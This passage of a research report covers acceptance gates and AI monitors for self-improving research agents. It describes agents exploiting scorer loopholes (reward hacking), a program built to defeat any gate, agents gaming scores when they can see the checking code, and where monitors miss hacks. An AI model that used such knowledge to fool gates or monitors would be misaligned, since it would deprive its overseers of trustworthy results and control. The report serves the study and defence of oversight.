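A private score can catch an agent that has fitted its answer to the visible data, but a flaw in the scoring rule inflates both the public and private scores. Ganesan credits private scores and tests of the scorers on known right and wrong answers with keeping the results trustworthy, but the private scores deserve less of the credit in these cases. The one-parameter network could add hidden numbers, and only the way of counting its parameters was wrong. The quantum task had no hidden data. In the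 first planet case, the list of dips scored 94.5 on public data and 77.5 on hidden data, but the same list got only 30.5 and 21.75 from a corrected scorer.

Ganesan recorded 104 runs in these campaigns, and 39 of them improved on the public score of their starting solution. Eight of those 39 gains came at least partly from a scorer that he later corrected. In two of the four gaming cases, the agents had described the loophole in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

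### When an agent writes the scorer

The Infinity Machine also has an autonomous mode, in which an agent chooses a research problem and writes the scorer for it. Normally a person has to approve a scorer an agent writes, but in this mode three machine checks replace that approval.

The agent that writes the scorer also supplies at least four test cases with known answers. The kernel runs the scorer on them and checks that it gives the stated value for each valid case and rejects the invalid ones. This catches many programming errors, but an agent that has misunderstood the problem may make the same mistake in both the scorer and the test cases.

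A different agent then tries to make invalid solutions that the scorer will accept, and the kernel runs each one to test whether the scorer accepts it. This agent also checks that the problem is still open and that the record to beat is up to date. If it finds a fault, the first agent gets a chance to repair the task.

In the last check, after the search ends, a new agent receives the problem and the best solution but never sees the scorer. It writes its own checking program, and the kernel compares that program's result with the scorer's.

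Ganesan ran this mode three times, for a total of $27.42. In the first run, the agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes and gave the record as 215 code words. The attacking agent found a public code with 223, which prevented the system from announcing a rediscovered result as new. All three runs tied existing records.

The second run had a more serious fault. Its goal was to sort 31 numbers with fewer than 180 comparisons, so a smaller number n should have earned a higher score. The agent entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, and the kernel calculated

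score = (n − 175) / (186 − 175)

An ordinary solution with 186 comparisons therefore scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The final check and the report both use the highest-scoring solution, so the system would have left the new record in its files and reported a worse solution.

None of the three checks caught this. The kernel had confirmed that the scorer counted comparisons correctly, but not that a better count earned a better score. The attacking agent assumed that the range worked as intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that two scores disagreed, but did not work out why. The error did no harm because the search never found a solution with 179 comparisons.

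The missing check would have taken very little work, because the agent's test cases already included valid solutions with 180, 181 and 186 comparisons. The kernel only had to confirm that their scores came out in the right order. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on the chip task, but caught it before any agent started work.

### How much the operator contributed

The Infinity Machine is one person's report on a small system, with one model doing the research and no repeated runs for comparison. For all the record-breaking results, Ganesan chose the problem, wrote the scorer and updated the agents' notes between sessions. These results also came from the original genome, because the gate had rejected the only change it tested.

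Some of Ganesan's own changes to the system were decisive. In the first session on one quantum problem, the agents found nothing, and two of the six did not run a search. Ganesan replaced the list of research strategies by hand, and in the next session the agents improved on the published result. He made these changes in the kernel, and they never passed through the gate. The system is therefore a useful example of how to build a gate, but it provides no evidence yet that an agent can improve itself through one.

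### Rollback and consent

The Infinity Machine saves a history of its genome, so its operator can return to any earlier version. A rollback restores the prompts, tools and playbook together, which avoids the problem Tallam found when restoring an agent's description of itself but not its memories. The October runs did not test rollback, however, because there were no accepted changes to undo.

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a May 2026 system that combines rollback with user consent. MOSS rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an assistant that people use through ordinary messaging services. It collects conversations that the assistant handled badly, has a coding agent write a fix, and tries the new version on the same requests in isolated copies. It then tells the user the new version is ready and waits for their agreement before making the swap. The user can read the plan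 and the changed code before deciding.

After the swap, a separate program checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. The program confirms the change if it gets three clean results in a row, and otherwise restores the last version known to work. These checks show only that the assistant is running, so an assistant that had become less careful with private data would still pass.

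In a test on four office tasks, MOSS raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.61. But Cai and colleagues used the same four tasks to develop the fix and to measure it, so the result doesn't show how well the fix works on other tasks. They also had the software consent automatically, so the test didn't measure whether users would make good decisions.

A rollback may not undo everything a change did. MOSS keeps the user's conversations and the assistant's memory outside the part it replaces so that the user loses nothing in a swap, but this also means that restoring the old code doesn't remove anything a faulty version wrote to memory. After Meiklejohn abandoned two attempts and removed them from the project folder, more than 1,100 of their files remained in shared storage, and a later attempt used 131 of them. Those files made little difference to the results, but the program had no record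 of where each file had come from.

### What a gate costs

Srikanth and colleagues found that evaluating candidates cost far more than proposing them. Testing the playbook on five small programming tasks took 57 minutes and $8.22, more than twice the $3.46 that the first autonomous run spent on its whole search. Testing a change to training code would cost even more, because it requires training a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduced the expense by trying each new version on ten tasks first, then on 50 more if it could still edit code, and on another 140 only if it was among the best. However, a good version can do poorly in an early round by chance and never get a full test.

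Noise can make The Infinity Machine's gate reject good changes and accept bad ones. Suppose the measured difference on each of the two sets of tasks has a standard deviation of 0.05 due to chance. The gate would then reject a change that truly improves both sets by 0.02 about 29% of the time, and accept a change that truly worsens both by 0.05 about 12% of the time. Running every task four times would cut both error rates to about 4.5%, but would have raised the cost of testing the playbook from about $8 to $33.

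In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) measured how often acceptance tests, or gates, accepted bad changes and rejected good ones when agents edited their own scaffolds for 30 rounds. With a simple gate that accepted any higher score, between 35% and 65% of the accepted changes were not real improvements, depending on the model and task. One very strict gate accepted nothing. Their own gate, TRUST, almost never accepted a bad change, but it accepted only about 11% to 21% of the good ones.

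Surprisingly, this caution did little to limit the agents' gains. Agents with TRUST gained 24.8 points on average, compared with 23.6 for those with the simple gate, though the simple gate did better in two of the six comparisons. A few real improvements were apparently enough, and the agents with TRUST didn't have to recover from bad changes. The result might be different in research where good ideas are rare and each one takes days to test.

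An average score can also hide damage, since it rises even when a change fixes eight problems and breaks seven. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that under a gate based on averages, agents lost the ability to solve up to 45.6% of the tasks they could already solve. The paper's alternative compares the agent before and after the change, task by task, and accepts the change only if wins clearly outnumber losses. Eight wins and no losses is convincing because it would happen only once in 256 tries if wins and losses were equally likely. Five wins and three losses is not, because a result at least that good would happen 36% of the time. The method produced the best final score in all 20 comparisons, but it can miss small but real improvements.

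Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use, even if the agent never sees them, because each new version builds on whatever happened to pass. AIDE² may be an example. On four outside benchmarks, its final version matched or beat the one that people had built, but on two of the four, the version from about halfway through the run did better than the final one. The difference could be chance, or the later changes may have suited the private tests more than research in general. New tests solve the problem, but someone has to write them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that blocks any change supported only by an old set of tests, so research has to stop if nobody supplies new ones.

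Holding large gains for human review delays some of the best changes. MOSS's improvement of 0.36 would have exceeded the Infinity Machine's limit and been held. Nobody has measured how long such reviews take or how many of the held changes are real improvements. The limit also misses small false gains, since the quantum code that did not work scored only about 0.01 higher than the code that did.

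A gate can even keep a system from reaching a better agent. Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best version scored worse than their own parents. The system could build on them because it kept an archive of working versions instead of only the current best. A laboratory could do the same and still apply a strict gate to the version it uses, but it would have to test many versions that it never adopts.

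## What can be proved about acceptance gates

More testing makes a gate's mistakes rarer, but several recent papers prove that, in general, no gate can adopt every real improvement and nothing else. The proofs rest on assumptions that a designer can often avoid by limiting what the agent may change or by running more tests.

### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent and its proposed replacement as computer programs. The current program is p, the candidate is q, and J is a program's true quality, which tests may be unable to measure fully. The gate is also a program, and it must always finish and answer either "accept" or "reject".

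A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements:

if the gate accepts q, then J(q) > J(p)

It is complete if it accepts all of them:

if J(q) > J(p), then the gate accepts q

A sound gate never makes a false acceptance, and a complete gate never makes a false rejection. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

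The proof that no gate can be both uses a deliberately crude measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and prints 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The current program p just prints 0, so it scores 0. The candidate q contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, print 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, print 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q prints 0 and is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q prints 1 and is better than p, so the gate isn't complete. The gate has to either accept or reject q, so it can't be both sound and complete.

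The logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs like q, which refer to their own code, always exist. The argument needs a gate that always finishes, because if the gate ran forever on q, q would never print anything. Any measure that depends only on what a program does could replace the crude measure of quality, as long as some program scores higher than another.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem (1953). Rice showed that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to "better than p" because some programs have this property and others don't. The new proof also shows how to construct, for any given gate, a candidate that defeats it. This candidate is an extreme case of reward hacking because it uses the gate's decision to choose how to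 behave.

### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

A research loop only has to find a good change among the agent's proposals. This sounds easier than judging every conceivable change, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a searcher, a program that can read the code generating the proposals. The searcher must return an improvement whenever the proposals include one, and never return anything else.

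This is impossible too. Let the first proposal be a program q that runs the searcher on this same list, then prints 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it doesn't. Every other proposal is a copy of p. If the searcher picks q, it has picked something no better than p. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has returned either nothing or a copy of p.

Randomness doesn't help, even though q can't predict a coin flip. Suppose a gate accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3 and everything else with probability at most 1/3. Since the gate always finishes, it can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips on a given candidate. An ordinary program could try them all, calculate the exact chance of acceptance, and accept if the chance is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate with no randomness, which the first proof rules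 out.

A laboratory can also hide the gate's code from the agent. The candidate that defeats the gate still exists, but the agent will find it harder to construct. This protection weakens over time if the agent sees which of its proposals passed, and faster if it sees the reviewer's comments.

The theorem applies only to programs that always stop with an answer, so it doesn't cover human reviewers. That doesn't show that people judge better than such programs do.

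### What a time limit restores

The guarantees hold again if the gate scores only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, T, and checks a limited number of proposals. The gate can then run the current program and each candidate for T steps and pick the first candidate with a higher score. The self-referential program is no longer a problem because it has to run the gate before it can print anything. The gate takes more than T steps, since it runs other programs for that long, so the self-referential program runs out of time and scores 0.

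Most research loops already have such limits, like the five minutes that autoresearch allows for each training run. But with a time limit, the guarantee covers only the score achieved within that limit, which can rise while true quality falls. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of updates which, in the case of ten tasks, starts from an agent that solves all ten but takes too long on each. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another.

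| Updates accepted | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

All five updates meet the gate's criterion, but the agent ends up half as capable. The same construction works for any even number of tasks, and the two scores always meet at half that number. The loss occurs without anyone trying to fool the gate, because it falls on something the gate doesn't measure, much as agents lost caution in loops that scored only their performance.

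Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast an agent could drift if it adapted to the schedule of those tests.

A gate can instead stay sound for behavior of any length by giving up completeness. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, works this way. It rewrites its code only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite is an improvement. Such a gate always misses infinitely many improvements, because proving that q beats p may require proving that p will never print 1, and no fixed set of proof rules can prove this for every program that never prints 1.

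### Small error rates over a long run

Practical gates make occasional mistakes, which add up over many changes. If a gate accepts 1% of dangerous changes and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops all of 100 dangerous changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

To keep the total risk low forever, the gate has to become stricter as it goes. Suppose its false-acceptance rate for the nth change is 0.01/n². Even if every change is dangerous, the expected number of false acceptances is

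0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0164

The chance of ever accepting a dangerous change therefore stays below 1.7%, however long the process runs.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what this strictness does to good changes. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is dangerous, and aₙ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. The paper sets two conditions:

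δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite

The first limits the total risk. The second means that the agent never stops changing, but not that it keeps improving, because a safe change may be useless.

The conditions conflict when safe and dangerous changes look alike to the gate. If every result that a safe change can produce is also one that a dangerous change can produce, the gate can't exclude all the dangerous changes without excluding all the safe ones. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that

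aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where C depends on how much the two groups overlap and β is between 0 and 1. Now suppose that δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, as in the example. Provided the evidence for safety is never too overwhelming, one can choose β so that the right-hand side also has a finite sum. The gate then accepts only a finite expected number of safe changes, so meeting the first condition rules out the second.

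The numbers can be very bad. Suppose the gate gives each change a safety score with bell-curve noise, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than dangerous ones. The inequality then holds with C = 2.72 and β = 2/3, so for the strict gate above

aₙ ≤ 2.72 × (0.01/n²)^(2/3) ≈ 0.126 / n^(4/3)

These limits add up to about 0.45, so even if the agent proposed a safe change at every step forever, the gate would on average accept less than half of one change in total. The best possible gate accepts 9.2% of safe changes at the first step, 0.33% at the tenth and 0.009% at the hundredth, for an average total of about a quarter of a change.

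A finite run is less restrictive. Suppose a laboratory can tolerate one expected false acceptance over the whole run and spreads that risk evenly across the proposals. With the same safety score, the best gate accepts about nine of 100 safe changes, 33 of 10,000 and 87 of a million, so increasing the number of proposals ten-thousandfold increases the number accepted less than tenfold.

### Ways around the conflict

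The conflict depends on how quickly the gate becomes stricter. If δₙ shrinks like 1/(n × (ln n)²), its sum is still finite, but the best gate can meet both conditions. Scrivens points out that this exception has little practical value, because the number of accepted changes still grows more slowly than any power of the number of proposals.

A more useful escape is to keep the agent in a region with no dangerous changes. Suppose a model with weights θ₀ is safe by a margin m, for example because a robot it controls stays at least that far from every obstacle. Suppose also that moving the weights by a distance d can change the robot's path by at most L × d. Every set of weights within a distance

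r = m / L

of θ₀ is then safe. The gate only has to measure the distance, which takes almost no computing. When the agent reaches the edge of this region, the laboratory can test the model again, calculate a new margin and draw a new region around it.

Scrivens presents this as evidence that laboratories should verify changes instead of classifying them as safe or dangerous. The distinction seems less fundamental than Scrivens suggests, because a classifier that measured the distance from θ₀ could draw exactly the same line. The method works because someone has already shown that the region is safe, so safe and dangerous changes no longer overlap inside it.

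*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests both approaches on a simulated robot whose controller has 240 weights. All 18 classifiers failed the two conditions. One that kept learning from new data rejected everything after step 42. But any gate with a constant error rate fails the first condition by definition, so the 18 failures are weaker evidence than they seem.

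The distance check made no false acceptances in 500 steps. Its drawback was the region's small radius of 0.0073. Searching for better controllers within a single region improved performance by about 3%.

Scrivens also applied the method to the language model Qwen2.5-7B during 200 steps of further training. The gate accepted 79% of the steps and drew 42 new regions, with no detected safety violations. On a model of this size, however, L was an estimate and not a proven limit. The safety of each region also depends on the test that certifies its center, and a broader test with 50 prompts caught 20 violations that the simpler safety check missed.

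A laboratory can also reduce the overlap by collecting more evidence. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's formal proof with a statistical test. They set a total risk δ for the whole run and allow the kth candidate they test a false-acceptance rate of

αₖ = δ / (k × (k + 1))

These rates add up to δ, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. To keep accepting good changes, the gate tests later candidates more thoroughly. If a candidate's true improvement is μ, and the gate should miss such a candidate with probability at most β (an error rate here, unrelated to the exponent above), then it is enough to compare the two versions on

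n > (2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

test items. With a total risk of 5%, an improvement of five points and a 10% chance of missing it, this means about 9,500 items for the first candidate, 20,100 for the hundredth and 30,200 for the ten-thousandth. The gate becomes enormously stricter, yet the amount of testing per candidate only triples.

This is consistent with Scrivens's theorem, which keeps the overlap fixed. In the bell-curve example, averaging nine independent scores for each change would triple the separation between safe and dangerous changes. The best gate could then accept about 40,000 of a million safe changes instead of 87, at the same total risk. But averaging helps only if the overlap comes from noise, not if the tests fail to measure the relevant danger.

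### When an agent outgrows its evidence

A test score is useful only if it predicts how the agent will do on new cases. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when the score stops predicting this for an agent that can change the kinds of rules it is able to learn.

The capacity, or VC dimension, of a family of yes-or-no rules measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that accept every number above some threshold have a capacity of one. They can label any single number either way, but none of them can accept 3 and reject 7, and every other pair has the same problem. The rules that accept every number between two limits have a capacity of two. They can label any two numbers in all four ways, but with three numbers, they can't accept the outer two and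 reject the middle one.

The paper's example uses polynomials that classify an input as positive wherever their value is above zero. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so this family has a capacity of d + 1. A polynomial of degree nine can match any set of labels on ten examples, even random labels, so a perfect score on those ten is no evidence that it will label an eleventh correctly.

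An agent might raise the degree whenever doing so improves the fit to its data. Each increase looks reasonable, but without a cap the capacity can grow forever.

By the boundary theorem, the agent can learn with a general guarantee if and only if the union of all the rule families it could ever reach has finite capacity. A general guarantee means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best rule in the family, whatever source the examples come from.

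The proof applies a classic theorem about fixed families to the combined family. If the capacity is finite, the measured error is close to the true error for every rule at once, given enough examples. If the capacity is infinite, then for any number of examples, the family can label some much larger set of points in every possible way, so the labels the agent has seen don't restrict the labels of the other points.

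Limiting the capacity of each family separately isn't enough. A family with only one rule has zero capacity, but an agent that can swap that rule for any other can reach every possible rule.

### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule with two requirements. The first is a clear improvement on validation data, meaning examples that the agent didn't train on:

new measured error ≤ old measured error − (2ε + τ)

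Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the real improvement the designer wants. The second requirement, a capacity cap, is that the new version must stay within a fixed collection of rules whose capacity is at most K, where K depends on the amount of training data.

Suppose ε is two percentage points, τ is one point, and the current version has a measured error of 20%. A candidate must then have a measured error of 15% or less. Its true error is at most 17%, while the current version's is at least 18%, so the true error has fallen by at least one point. The Infinity Machine's gate, which lets a score drop by 0.03, does not guarantee this.

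The rule also limits how many changes an agent can make. If the true error starts at 20% and the best rule in the collection has an error of 5%, the gate can accept at most 15 changes that each lower the error by at least one percentage point.

The guarantee holds with high probability, but only if the examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change, and the designer fixes the collection, the cap and the margin before looking at the validation data. The agent must also be unable to edit the gate, because otherwise it could raise its score by removing the cap. Wang and colleagues say they haven't solved this problem, because any system that protects the gate must itself be protected. Wu and colleagues also require a layer that candidates can't rewrite.

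The margin is expensive. Leaving out a constant factor, ε is about

√((K + ln(1/0.05)) / n)

for n validation examples and 95% confidence. With a modest capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, ε is about ten points, so the gate would reject any improvement of less than 20 points. Reducing that to two points would take about a million examples.

### Do the theorems apply to real research agents?

The theorem about soundness and completeness is a worst-case result. It proves that every gate fails on some candidate, but not that a research agent will ever propose such a candidate. It also doesn't establish how often a particular gate makes mistakes, so it can't help a laboratory choose between two gates.

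The best reply is that a research agent looks for changes that will pass, rather than proposing them at random, and it can do this with a rough prediction of what the gate accepts, even without a copy of the gate's code. The Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its score more often when it could see the checking code, which is a mild version of the same problem. The agent that became faster but less capable did so without an adversary. That example is probably more useful to a designer than the impossibility theorem, because it involves an ordinary loop with an ordinary time limit.

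The finite results matter much more here than the infinite sums, because no laboratory runs a loop forever. Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be good enough for about 100 changes if the laboratory can tolerate some risk. But at the pace of Karpathy's autoresearch run, 10,000 proposals would take only about a month. If one proposal in 100 is dangerous, a gate with a 1% false-acceptance rate has only a 37% chance of stopping every dangerous change in a run of that length.

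The objection to capacity bounds is stronger. Large neural networks can memorise random labels, yet after ordinary training they often do well on new data, which the theory doesn't predict. A network's capacity generally grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the Two-Gate formula would therefore require about ten trillion validation examples to bring ε down to one percentage point, which makes the rule unusable at that scale.

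Wang and colleagues reply that the success of large networks doesn't provide a guarantee once an agent can keep changing the network and selecting changes on limited evidence. That is true, but it doesn't imply that such an agent will fail. Their proof that an agent will push its capacity to infinity also assumes that the agent is rewarded directly for greater capacity, which is unusual.

A better approach is to limit what the agent can learn from the tests instead of limiting the size of the model. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a gate that hides its test items and reveals only whether it accepted each change. If the gate accepts at most k of the agent's T proposals, there are at most (T + 1)ᵏ possible histories of decisions. The number of test items needed depends on this count, not on the number of weights. For 100 proposals and ten acceptances, about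 44,000 items, a large but feasible number for a laboratory, are enough to measure every gain to within five points with 95% confidence.

### What a guarantee costs

Hamm and Zhang also measured how much improvement is lost when a gate provides a guarantee. They simulated agents with six categories of task and a gate whose margin was large enough for their proofs to apply. The gates accepted 608,743 changes, none of which lowered the true average score. With 100 test items per category, however, the margin was 19 points, and the gates accepted only one change in 18,000 runs.

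More data solved much of the problem. One version of the gate also compared every category with its starting level to protect against slow losses. When this version had 20,000 items per category instead of 1,200, its gain rose from 42% to 86% of what was possible with perfect measurement if the categories conflicted moderately, and from 14% to 77% if they conflicted strongly.

They then tried smaller margins, which carry no guarantee, on a real language model. Qwen3-4B rewrote its own prompt for six kinds of mathematical task. In 13 of 30 runs, gates based only on the average score accepted a prompt that lowered the score in some category by more than 20 points. In one run, the first accepted change raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered the score on simple geometry from 29% to 8%. Later changes reversed these losses, so none of the 30 final prompts showed them. A laboratory that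 tested only the final version would have missed every case, although users would have had the worse version in the meantime.

Comparing each category with its starting level prevented all such losses in 15 runs. The average gain was about six points lower than the 44 points achieved with a gate that accepted any higher score.

The choice of guarantee matters as much as the amount of data. Gao and colleagues tested two gates that, like the one proposed by Wu and colleagues, limit the chance of accepting even one bad change in a whole run. Together, they accepted three changes across all their runs. Each gate had only 200 validation examples, and by the sample-size formula above, even a 25-point improvement can require about 380 examples.

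TRUST instead limits the share of accepted changes that are bad, which allows it to accept many more good ones. The formal guarantee is weak as a result. With the settings in the main experiments, it allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to make the agent at least ten points worse. In practice, only 2.8% of accepted changes failed to improve the agent, so the case for TRUST rests mostly on its results rather than its theorem.

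*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an even more conservative gate. It divides a fixed risk among an unlimited number of changes and rejects a change whenever the evidence is inconclusive, so it may go on rejecting changes indefinitely. Even so, the paper doesn't prove that the whole system is safe when the agent proposes its own changes, because the agent may learn to exploit the remaining statistical slack.

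These guarantees all cover only what the tests measure. Hamm and Zhang give the example of an agent with several safeguards against the same failure. A change that removes one safeguard doesn't alter any score, so none of these gates has a basis for rejecting it.

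## AI monitors that read the agents' work

Someone who read the agent's record would see it remove the safeguard, even if no score changed. But the records are too long for people to read routinely. In HackBench, Li and colleagues' set of records that contain reward hacks, the median record is 1.06 million characters long. A person would need about 12 hours to read that much ordinary prose, and the misconduct may be a single command. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents working nonstop would write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, the researchers could read only 1% of the output.

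Laboratories therefore use monitors, which are AI models that read an agent's record and flag misconduct.

### What a monitor reads and what happens to a flag

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor may read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In HackBench, the monitor gets the task instructions and the whole record, with every command numbered. It returns the numbers of the commands it classifies as part of a hack, or an empty list if it finds none. Other monitors return a suspicion score, and the laboratory sets the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also raises more false alarms.

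A live monitor reads each action before it runs and can block it, as Anthropic's classifier for sandbox escapes does. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards. It can't prevent harm, but it can process the whole record at once, which helps if the steps of a hack are hours apart. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed among its safeguards offline monitoring of internal Claude Code use and monitoring of proposed changes to shared code.

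Many flags go to another AI model before a person sees them. The first stage of Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, The Next Web reports. That is only 2% of the total, but a person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. Offline checks can also find problems late. One of the incidents happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

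### How HackBench tests monitors

HackBench's 169 records come from 13 machine-learning research tasks, such as training a language model on a fixed computing budget or teaching an image generator a new concept from 15 pictures. The agents had only a simple command line.

GPT-5.6 Sol found the 41 records with natural hacks by searching a larger set in chunks, and people checked its findings. The natural hacks in the benchmark are probably easier to find than average, because the benchmark excludes any that Sol missed.

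GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, made each of the other 128 records by inserting the commands for a chosen type of hack into an honest record and editing any later output that those commands would have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked that each insertion was really a hack and that the record was still consistent, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed. With this method, it is known exactly which commands are hacks. However, the reasoning around them came from an agent that was working honestly, so it may give a monitor fewer clues than the reasoning of an agent that was cheating.

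Li and colleagues score the monitors with three measures:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all hacking commands

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a record contains four hacking commands, and a monitor flags five commands, three of them correctly. Its precision is 60% (3/5), its recall is 75% (3/4), and its F1 is 67%. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a monitor can't get a good score by flagging everything.

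The table gives each monitor's average over the 169 records, in percent. F1 is calculated for each record and then averaged, so it doesn't match the F1 formula applied to the other two columns.

| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.5 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 54.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 54.6 |
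| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.0 | 44.7 | 38.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 33.0 |

Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands in an average record. When a hack has several steps, finding one is enough to alert a person. But the median record has only one hacking command, and a monitor that misses it misses the whole hack. GLM-5.2 ranked last as a monitor even though it had inserted most of the hacks, which suggests that writing a hack is much easier than finding one.

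Monitoring is difficult partly because the monitor has to understand the task. In one task, agents improve the training of simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper. A hopper that never moves still earns about 1,000 points per attempt for staying upright. The commands that produce this behavior look like ordinary training, so a monitor has to know that the robot was supposed to hop.

Li and colleagues give no scores for each kind of hack. More importantly, every record in HackBench contains a hack, so the results don't show how often a monitor would flag a run that contains none.

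### What false alarms cost

Most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if it flags only 1% of honest commands. The median record has 264 commands. If 263 of them are honest, the monitor raises about 2.6 false alarms for one real hack, so even if it always catches the hack, only 28% of its flags are correct.

The ratio gets much worse when hacks are rare. If one run in 20 contains a hack, the same monitor raises about 53 false alarms for each real one. At five minutes per flag, a researcher would need four and a half hours to find one hack. Lermen warns that false alarms also make people complacent, so the researcher may not look closely at a real one.

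Halting the agent at every flag can take even more time. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest commands, an honest agent that runs 264 commands has a 7% chance (0.99²⁶⁴) of finishing without an interruption. If a person takes half an hour to clear each flag, the halts delay the run by about 80 minutes on average, and a halt at midnight may stop work until morning. The monitor would have to flag no more than about one honest command in 2,500 for nine in ten such runs to finish without a halt. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but a real monitor may flag the same harmless command every time the agent uses it.

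Claude Opus 5's false-flag rate is probably below 1%. Its precision of about 70% suggests less than one false flag in a typical record with a single hacking command. Its false-flag rate on fully honest records could be higher or lower.

A laboratory can avoid many of these delays by halting only actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or deploying a model. A person can usually review a suspected inflated score after the run, because it does little damage until someone relies on it. Nobody seems to have measured how much research a working laboratory loses to false alarms.

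### Hacking or honest failure?

Honest failures are especially hard for a monitor to distinguish from cheating, because ordinary mistakes can also make an agent's score exceed its real progress. Kezendirane (2026) tested whether monitors can tell the two apart in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. An agent based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B had to match orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, so it could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence.

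Software labeled each run by replaying it, reversing any suspected manipulation and checking whether the score fell. Of 60 runs, 14 contained an attempted hack, 35 were honest failures, nine were honest successes and two fit none of these groups. Kezendirane gave two models the same records with two different prompts, and compared the models with a program that checked two fixed rules.

| Monitor | Hacks caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
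|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first prompt | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small model's prompt mostly traded false alarms for missed hacks. The more capable model distinguished hacks from failures better, though 14 hacks are too few to measure the difference precisely. The rules did best because they described the two known hacks exactly.

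Kezendirane then tried a hack that neither the rules nor the prompts described, in which the agent padded its list with orders nobody had asked for. Gemini usually described the padding correctly but didn't flag it in any of 30 runs, even with a prompt that defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. The small Llama model flagged all 25 cases in the larger test and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But counting only correct flags would overrate it, because its explanations described things that had not happened, and it also flagged 15 of the honest runs when it got additional evidence about each step.

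Rules are therefore the better choice for known hacks, since they cost almost nothing to run and rarely interrupt honest work. Laboratories need AI monitors mainly for unanticipated hacks, but the monitors were least reliable on those in this test. AISI revised its own cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

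### Automated code review

An AI reviewer has much less to read if it looks only at the changes an agent makes to shared code. At Anthropic, Claude checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic ran the same review on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind previous incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

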